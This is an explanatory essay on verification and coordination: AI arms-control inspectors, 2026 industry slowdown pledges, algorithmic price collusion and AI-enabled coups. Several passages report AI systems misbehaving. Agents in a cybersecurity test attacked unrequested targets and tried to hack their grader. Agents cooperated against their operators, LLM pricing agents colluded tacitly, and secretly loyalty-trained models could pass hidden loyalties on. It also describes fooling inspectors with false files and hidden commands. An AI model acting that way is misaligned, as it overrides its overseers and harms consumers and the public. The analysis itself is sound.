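The second check raises the chance that a violator escapes from 5 to about 10 per cent, but removes nearly all the false alarms. Two AI inspectors based on the same model would be closer to the last row, because the same innocent pattern could mislead both. A power meter and a whistleblower are less likely to make the same mistake, which is a good reason for Baker and colleagues' different layers. But a government that plans to cheat will prepare for every layer it knows about, so even these checks might fail together.

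The states also have to decide how to interpret a refusal. Baker and colleagues mention that inspectors could presume a state guilty if it doesn't cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That would deter states from stalling, but it would repeat the mistake over Iraq if a state had other secrets to protect.

### Who builds the inspector, and can it be fooled?

Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia. Both companies are American, so China would have good reason to worry about hidden access. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the most serious problems for the chip-based layer. They suggest research into scanning finished chips and comparing them with the published design, but regard this as an open problem.

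The choice of model creates a similar difficulty. The state under inspection can't examine a secret model for bias or hidden instructions, but if the model is public, a cheat can practise on a private copy until it finds records that pass. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of public models. Keeping part of the test secret until the inspection might help, but the inspected state would have to accept questions it hadn't seen.

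A state could deceive even an honest AI inspector by giving it false files, or by hiding commands in the files like those that businesses used on shopping agents in the Microsoft market. Forethought suggests building a system that tries to tell whether its environment is real or counterfeit, and measuring how often it succeeds. Physical measurements make fraud harder, because false files would also have to match the electricity the site used.

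AI could help hide violations by writing thousands of consistent false records. More efficient training methods could also let a banned project use fewer than the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues' scheme is designed to detect. According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections have to be more intrusive when a weapon is smaller, quicker to make or more like a civilian product, all of which could be true of AI.

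But AI could also make it easier to watch a rival from outside. Talks on freezing nuclear arsenals failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman argue that the later SALT I talks succeeded because satellites had improved since then. Most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself. AI that analysed satellite images quickly might therefore do more for arms control than a sealed inspector, at least for things visible from space. Such AI would also help find targets, so it wouldn't make rivals safer in every respect.

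### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that states use AI agents that follow instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. The proposal is partly a response to the problem that states may find the necessary monitoring unacceptable. It extends the idea of "law-following AI", which The ALI Adviser describes as agents that are loyal to the people they serve but refuse to act illegally. *Law-Following AI 3* explains that if AI agents will obey unlawful orders, it is harder for states to make credible promises now about what they will do once they have very advanced AI.

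Suppose two navies use AI agents to steer their patrol ships, and a treaty bans the ships from certain waters. Each side would ordinarily want to see the other's patrol plans. But if the agents were built to follow the treaty, each side might only need proof that every ship runs the agreed software, which remote attestation could supply without revealing the plans. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, each side would learn about compliance and very little else.

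This works only if the agents control everything the treaty covers. A navy could send a ship with a human crew, replace the software after the check, or feed the agent false coordinates that placed the ship outside the banned waters when it was inside them. Each state would also like its agents to interpret vague clauses in its favour. And if one side's breach releases the other from the treaty, the other side's agents need reliable evidence of the breach, so someone still has to monitor compliance.

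### When nobody acts on an alarm

Even a perfect inspector deters cheating only if detection leads to a penalty. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the state that detects cheating punishes it by withdrawing concessions, building weapons or attacking, so no court is needed. But that state must be willing and able to respond. If it has closed its own AI laboratories under the agreement, it may need a year to restart them, and by then the cheat may be too far ahead.

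The INF Treaty shows how limited the response to a suspected violation can be. The United States accused Russia of building a banned missile, Russia denied it, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, also lists the Open Skies Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe as abandoned. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in the inspections and information exchanges under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons.

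Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a deal before the means of enforcing it matter, and that they don't seem to be open to one today. Coe and Vaynman would answer that the two problems are connected. In their view, domestic opposition to arms control is strong largely because neither side will accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other's sceptics. A safer inspector could therefore persuade governments that want a deal but fear exposing their secrets, though it would do little to sway a government that expects to win the race.

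## The attempts of 2026 to slow AI development by agreement

In 2026, the companies that build the most advanced AI models began to ask for the race to slow down, and the American and Chinese governments began to talk about its dangers. The companies include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. They were in a similar position to the two companies in the testing example, because each could gain if all slowed down but would lose ground by slowing down alone.

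### A promise that depends on the lead

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The old pledge bound only the company that made it, and in the prisoner's dilemma a company that binds itself alone gets a payoff of 0 if its rival rushes. The new pledge is easier to keep, but it has the least effect when competition is closest. It also wasn't part of an agreement, since no other company promised anything in return.

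### The July letter

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society might need more time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown rather than to begin one.

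John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Researchers at two rival companies may all dislike the race but keep racing because each side thinks the other is eager to continue. A public list of names can correct that mistake. The statement therefore helped with the first step of an agreement, learning what each party wants, but it contained no terms or promises.

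Fortune (2026) suggests that the signatories chose cautious wording because of the regulatory climate. Export controls had already forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. So the government could restrain American companies, but the companies had no agreement with each other that it could enforce.

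The companies could have borrowed terms from an older proposal. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, suggests that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work, and the other developers are told and pause related work. They resume only after adding precautions and meeting agreed safety thresholds. Since rivals also stop, a developer loses less by admitting that its model failed. But someone would still have to verify that the rivals had stopped.

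### Pauses without an agreement

OpenAI gained its own reason to slow down in July, when a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading them. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after agents probed American government websites.

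These pauses delayed OpenAI, but they didn't require an agreement. In the testing example, a company gains 2 by rushing if its rival tests, and 1 if its rival also rushes. If it expects to lose more than 2 from its own model's misbehaviour, through lawsuits or lost customers, testing is the better choice whatever its rival does. OpenAI's pauses are therefore evidence that fear of an accident can slow a company down. They are much weaker evidence of what companies do when the danger falls mainly on other people, which is when an agreement is most needed.

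### Amodei's plan and OpenAI's reply

In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. The second was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He said this had greatly sped up progress since the summer.

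His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He suggests organisations such as METR, which tests AI models. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

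Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Within hours, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the pace had to slow. The news agency ANI reported that he also pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

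The companies had now promised part of the fourth step, checking, before they had completed the second, settling terms. This order can work, but no company had promised to limit its development to a particular speed. Evaluators could therefore report that a company had broken its own safety rules, but not that it was moving too fast. They also couldn't punish anyone, so they made violations more likely to be caught without increasing the penalty.

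Amodei warned that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a pact to delay new models might look like such an agreement. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists further obstacles, including competition with China, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would hold off this year while it worked on safety.

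### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole system. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

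The accord gave the companies common written terms on safety controls but set no limit on the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both get good reports even if one had found a much more lenient auditor.

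The third step, a promise that others can rely on, was weaker still. The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The only fine for breaking it is therefore the reputation or business a company would lose. If that loss were worth 1, the expected fine would be only 1 even if an auditor caught every violation, and the testing example needs an expected fine of 2.

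The accord could still make a law easier to pass. Its signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). A company that has publicly accepted outside audits would find it awkward to tell Congress that they are unworkable.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

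A few days before the accord, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another meeting planned for November. Neither contains a limit on AI or a way to verify compliance with one.

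The incident channel may be useful even without enforcement. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and breaks into a Chinese power station. China might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Both governments would prefer to avoid an unintended war, so this is closer to a matching problem than to the prisoner's dilemma, and a quick message could prevent the mistake. But a state that had ordered the attack could also use the channel to call it an accident.

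Slowing down is harder, and Trump ruled it out at the end of the summit, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at one to two years and said he didn't want to open the technology up to China.

Before the November talks in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out somewhat more specific aims, including sharing good methods for testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Shared test methods might eventually help the two countries settle terms, since they can't agree to ban a dangerous capability without agreeing on how to measure it.

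### The proposals of November

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, several companies again called for limits. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had by then begun work at Anthropic. He still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, but he now wants Congress to limit the speed of development and to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

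One of these limits is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. If each generation takes 180 days to build and work on the next can't start during the wait, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by 50 per cent, to 270 days. If AI had shortened the building time to 30 days, the same wait would quadruple the cycle, to 120 days. The rule therefore has the greatest effect when self-improvement is fastest, and a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year. In practice the delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models. A company might also try to divide one large advance into several small ones that each fall below the threshold for "much more capable".

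A regulator could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei proposes no specific thresholds and leaves them to a qualified agency. Such a law would still supply much of what the accord lacks, because an enforcer would have power over all American companies.

Anthropic adopted weaker versions of these rules on its own. It set itself a 14-day waiting period and delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if the company's security hadn't improved enough. According to Diario TI, he described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

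The delay is a better signal than an endorsement on social media because it requires a sacrifice. Amodei called it "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which will recover some of the lost time. The company had also just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on the stock market, so it could better afford to wait than a smaller rival.

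Other companies didn't match the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new models in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. The releases don't strictly contradict the endorsement, since a company can want a pact and still refuse to slow down before there is one. But the prisoner's dilemma predicts the same behavior from a company that only claims to want a pact, so the endorsement by itself is weak evidence that Google wants one.

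OpenAI proposed different terms. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and want companies to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, describes both this plan and Amodei's, and adds that eleven weeks after his first essay there were still "no new laws, no real enforcement". Waiting periods and intelligence limits measure different things, so the two companies would still have to negotiate some terms.

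Critics object to giving the largest companies so much influence over the rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because big companies can absorb fixed compliance costs that smaller ones can't. Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, which answers part of the objection, but a start-up that reached the frontier would still face those costs. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI safe without addressing how to control the officials who could shut it down.

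Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's strategy is part of the problem. Amodei wants the company to stay near the front so that rivals copy its safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that this also gives rivals a reason to build more powerful AI faster. He thinks the safety benefit doesn't justify the added speed, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low. Amodei concedes that staying ahead speeds up the field.

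### When power shifts too fast

Rivals may fail to agree even if both understand the danger and neither has any secrets. One reason, which the political scientist James Fearon describes in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that a side growing stronger can't credibly promise to be generous later.

Suppose two states, A and B, must divide a prize worth 1 now and another worth 1 next year. They can agree on a division or fight. Each would lose 0.1 by fighting, and the winner of a war now would get both prizes. A would win now with probability 0.9, but B is about to develop a powerful AI, after which A's chance would be only 0.1.

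A gets 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 on average by fighting now. B could give A all of this year's prize to keep the peace. But B could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting next year, so it will give A at most 0.2 then. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to A, which is less than 1.7, so A attacks.

Both states could do better than war, which gives B only 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If B could commit to giving A all of this year's prize and 0.75 of next year's, A would get 1.75 and B would get 0.25. But once B is strong, it has no reason to keep such a promise, and A knows this.

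| A's chance of winning next year | Most that peace can give A | Can B offer enough to prevent the war? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.9 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | No |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | No |

In this example, A attacks if its chance next year is below 0.6. Slower AI progress could therefore make peace easier by reducing how far power shifts before the two sides can bargain again. But they would have to agree on slower progress while power was still shifting quickly.

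Fighting between AI rivals could take forms short of war, such as sabotage, cutting off the other side's chips, or refusing to slow down while ahead. An agreement also has to settle what happens to the leader's advantage. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China. This would help preserve the American lead, but China would have to accept staying behind. Without the controls, China might use the slowdown to catch up. Software might help bind the side that is catching up, but only if a state couldn't switch it off.

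Private information about strength can also cause war, as in the earlier example of two countries dividing a territory. Even Americans disagree about how far the US leads China in AI. Trump estimates the lead at one to two years, while Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If China believes it is closer than Trump thinks, it will expect better terms than he would offer.

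### When companies know too much about each other

More information can make an AI race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a randomly chosen capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its care, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's care, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 1, a team regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

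Suppose there are two such hostile teams, and both know that one is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a care of 0.5, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. It will do so, because it prefers a nearly 20 per cent chance of a safe win to certain defeat. The leader can prevent this only by reducing its own care to 0.3, because the other team then couldn't get ahead even with no precautions. That leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.1, the chance would be 90 per cent.

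The table gives the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Three teams, *e* = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands only slightly improves its chance of winning by taking a little less care, but one that knows it is just behind can work out exactly how much care to give up to get ahead. Learning about rivals can also reduce the danger. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1 and *e* is 0.5, the danger falls from 56 to 42 per cent, because a team with a comfortable lead then knows that it can be careful and still win.

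Under Anthropic's February policy, the company would pause only if it were far enough ahead, which is also how the leader reasons in this model. The model also suggests that embedded evaluators should publish whether a company takes the required care, but reveal as little as possible about how close it is to its next breakthrough. This secrecy could have only a limited effect, because companies already learn a good deal about one another from public releases and test scores.

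The teams in the model also can't make agreements. If a regulator could require every team to choose a care level of 1, the most capable team would still win and the AI would be safe. Less enmity between teams would also help, which is one argument for holding meetings even if they produce no binding terms.

### Alarm as a reason to cooperate

The events of 2026 also support a more hopeful reading, in which fear of AI led rivals to cooperate. In July, employees of the companies wrote a letter, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no company could risk slowing down alone. By the end of September, the companies had signed an accord. By December, Anthropic had delayed its next model, though only by six weeks.

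Alarm can help companies keep an agreement to slow down by raising the loss they expect from rushing. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had reason to expect a greater loss. Amodei wanted every frontier company to behave as if the attack had happened to it, and noted that Anthropic and others had experienced similar but less severe incidents. If companies took his advice, several of them would expect a greater loss from rushing at the same time, and a smaller fine would be enough to keep them to an agreement.

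AI's clearest role in these events was to cause the alarm. The proposals rely mainly on people, namely auditors, board committees and embedded evaluators, to do the checking. These people may use AI tools, but none of the proposals depends on an AI mediator or a sealed AI inspector. The events therefore mostly test how people coordinate under pressure from AI, and provide only weak evidence about how well they might coordinate with its help.

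Not everyone is equally alarmed, however. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, while Trump insists that the United States must not slow down. Alarm may also fade if several months pass without a serious incident. An agreement that relied on alarm would then be weakest just as companies became confident enough to race again, unless they had already given someone the power to fine them.

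## Price cartels, seizures of power and coordination among the few

Competition law hinders a slowdown pact between AI companies because its purpose is to stop rivals from making agreements at other people's expense. Sellers who agree to keep prices high form a cartel, and they coordinate successfully while their customers pay more. Officers who plan a coup also coordinate, and they harm people outside the plot. Tools that make agreements easier could help both groups.

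### How prices rise without an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each sells 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre (the price minus the cost of the fuel) and earns €100. If one cuts its price by a cent and takes 900 litres of sales from the other, it sells 1,900 litres at a margin of 9 cents and earns €171 that day. The other matches the cut the next morning, and both then earn €90 a day. The first station gains €71 on the first day and loses €10 on every later day, so an owner who looks only a week ahead will cut the price.

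Now suppose both stations use software that matches a rival's price within 12 minutes. The station that cuts its price has the extra customers for only 1/120 of the day, and earns about €91 on the first day instead of €100. Cutting no longer pays, so both stations can keep a high price without their owners ever discussing it. Economists call this tacit collusion. Like the fishing rota at Alanya, it works because rivals notice cheating at once.

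### German petrol stations

Pricing software of this kind became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on margins in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Stations don't announce that they use such software, so the researchers looked for sudden shifts in how a station set prices, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two such shifts occurred within four weeks. Better-run stations might both buy the software and earn more, so the researchers relied on differences in adoption that came from a station's brand rather than its manager.

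Adoption raised margins only where stations had competitors. Assad, Clark and colleagues' 2021 draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* gives figures for areas with two stations:

| Stations using the software | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One of the two | None |
| Both | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38% |

There was no significant change at stations with no competitor in their postcode. This contrast is the study's best evidence, because software that only predicted demand better should have helped local monopolists too. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report similar results from a later version in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Margins rose almost 40 per cent where there were two or three stations and all of them adopted the software.

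Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that it had to learn. Stations in these areas also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, as in the example. But the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software, couldn't tell whether competing stations used the same program, and found no direct evidence that any company had broken the law.

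A German rule meant to help drivers find the cheapest fuel may have made tacit collusion between stations easier. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change in real time. The government introduced the rule partly because it feared such collusion, but the data also let each station's software track rivals' prices almost perfectly.

### RealPage and the rent cases

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used private data from competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts. It also alleged that competing property managers shared sensitive information at meetings RealPage hosted.

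A program that advises several landlords could raise rents by treating their buildings as one business. Suppose a building has 100 flats and earns $1,000 a month on each after running costs. If the landlord raises the rent by $50, ten tenants leave. The landlord gains $4,500 from the other 90 and loses $10,000 on the ten empty flats, so the increase loses money. But if six of the ten move to a building that uses the same software, that building's landlord gains $6,000, and the two landlords together are $500 better off.

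Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, looked for such behaviour in American rents from 2005 to 2019. They found that pricing software made rents respond faster to the market. Buildings that used it charged less than others during the recession of 2008 to 2010 and had fewer empty flats, then charged more in the recovery. But when more of a building's neighbours used the same software, its rents were higher and more of its flats were empty. Faster responses alone shouldn't produce both effects, although shared changes in costs might.

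In a statistical test on ten cities, Calder-Wang and Kim found evidence favouring the hypothesis that landlords using the same software priced as if to maximise their joint profit. They found no sign of this between users of different programs. They stress that they detected a pattern in prices, not an act of collusion.

They estimate the effect at $25 a month per flat, across about 4.2 million flats. Slides by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) on the same research give $53, and White House economists estimated $70 in 2024, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. An article on PYMNTS argues that the gain from coordinating should be small because apartment buildings are usually nearly full. In the example, the second building can take six new tenants only if it has six empty flats. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang,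 Igami and colleagues (2026) also say that pooled information could raise rents without collusion, and propose a method for telling the two apart.

The federal case ended in a settlement that a judge approved in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends rents, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least a year old. It must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the settlement includes no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing. One critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* said it "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy".

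Renters did get money from separate lawsuits. In October 2026 a court gave final approval to settlements of about $360 million, according to Monterose's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (2026). The companies deny wrongdoing, and the court never decided who was right, according to the settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's own case was still active after the federal settlement.

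If Calder-Wang and Kim's lower estimate is right, the $360 million in settlements equals less than four months of the extra rent, though the settlements cover about seven years. The comparison is rough because some landlords who used the software did not settle, and those who did had other legal costs. Still, a fine of this size would deter few landlords even if they were certain to be caught.

The federal settlement also deals mainly with private data. The German stations seem to have needed only public prices, so similar terms would not have stopped them.

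### Language models as sellers

The software at the German stations had to learn from experience, but language models can arrive at high prices much faster. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish et al., 2024) reports an early experiment in which two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximise its long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. The agents couldn't communicate, yet they soon charged prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions changed prices considerably.

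The agents' written plans often mentioned a fear of price wars. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a further test in which Fish and colleagues inserted this fear into the agents' reasoning. Prices rose significantly, so the fear probably helped cause the high prices and was not just an explanation added afterwards.

Later experiments tested whether this holds when sellers differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and told some agents to care about long-run profit and others only about current profit.

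| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The threat of a price war doesn't deter a short-sighted seller from undercutting a cartel, and a seller with poor data can't easily see that a rival has cut its price. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one still left prices 21 per cent too high, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

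However, four sellers are not always enough to restore competition. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) ran markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from four companies. The product cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.33, and the most profitable joint price was 2.05. Each seller earned 0.20 per round at the joint price and 0.08 at the competitive price, but a seller that alone cut its price to 1.50 would have earned 0.34. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 nevertheless captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from collusion, compared with 72 per cent for four copies of a small Gemini model and 24 per cent for four of a DeepSeek model. GPT-5 nano captured none, because its prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

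In mixed markets, the Gemini model tended to start with the highest price, and the Claude and DeepSeek models earned more by charging a few cents less. A regulator who punished the first seller to raise its price would therefore miss the sellers that gained most from the increase.

Telling models not to collude has had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that it worked on GPT-5-mini. Lee describes another experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the instructions didn't. All these markets had simulated customers, and no new seller could enter when prices rose. The experiments show that language models can collude without being told to, but provide little evidence of how often this happens in real shops.

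The law has trouble with both kinds of software. Clark and Ershov explain that competition authorities usually look for communication between rivals, so a company that independently installs pricing software breaks no rule in most countries. They suggest testing software in simulated markets before companies use it, and flagging programs that punish price cuts to keep prices high. This would be a useful check, but ordinary competitors also match a rival's lower price, so the test would have to examine whether the software keeps prices high over many rounds.

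### Rulers who need fewer people

Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, for instance, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove rulers' need for other people, and with it one of the main protections against tyranny.

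Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 3 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 go along is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance rises to about 74 per cent. The need for everyone to agree also made it nearly impossible for 100 homeowners to approve a new building, but here it protects people outside the plot.

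Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey him. A company executive could secretly train models to be loyal to her, and those models might pass the loyalty on to the models they help to build. Or a small group could temporarily have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. If any of these happened in the most powerful country, it could lead to a world dictatorship.

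One objection is that refusal was never a very reliable check. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers often join whichever side they expect to win, because they want to avoid fighting each other. Plotters who look likely to win may therefore need few real supporters. This weakens the example of the 100 people, since their decisions aren't independent. But plotters could also use AI to fake support, so AI is no safer if the objection is right.

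Others would have AI too, and defenders might use it to uncover a plot. This is a good reply if several groups have systems of similar quality, but a weaker one if AI research speeds up so much that a lead of a few months becomes decisive, which is what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about most.

A government could also refuse to automate its army, or buy only AI that rejects illegal orders. The first policy is hard to keep up if a rival's automated army is faster. The second might even improve on human soldiers, who may obey illegal orders out of fear for their families. But copies of one model will mostly make the same decision, whereas soldiers each make their own, so whoever can retrain the model can decide for all the copies.

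Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits for hidden loyalties, firm rules against helping with coups, and access to the strongest systems for more than one group. An army could buy from several developers so that no single developer controlled all its machines. Wider access also adds risk, because each additional group could misuse the systems or have them stolen.

AI systems themselves can also cooperate against their operators' wishes, as METR reported in August 2026 after investigating OpenAI's agents.

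No one has yet carried out a coup of the kind the paper describes, and armies still depend on people. The argument is a forecast of what would happen if that changed. Its claim about incentives seems sound, but nobody knows how soon machines could replace enough soldiers and officials for it to matter.

### Institutions that no longer need workers

Ordinary people could also lose power without any plot. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and states partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work more cheaply, each institution that replaces people gains an advantage over those that don't, and people lose bargaining power.

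Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 90 of it from people's work. A one-month general strike costs it 7.5. If machines come to produce 90 of the 100, the same strike costs only about 0.8, and the government can afford to ignore it.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the losses reinforce each other. Companies that depend less on workers can spend more of their money influencing governments, and governments that depend less on voters' taxes have less reason to restrain those companies. Culture might also stop helping people if AI systems produced most of it and made up much of its audience.

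This is the reverse of a cartel, in which a few people succeed in coordinating. Here, billions fail to coordinate because each employer, voter and government makes a choice that seems reasonable at the time. It closely resembles Alexander's coffee plantation, whose owner treats his workers decently only while he needs them.

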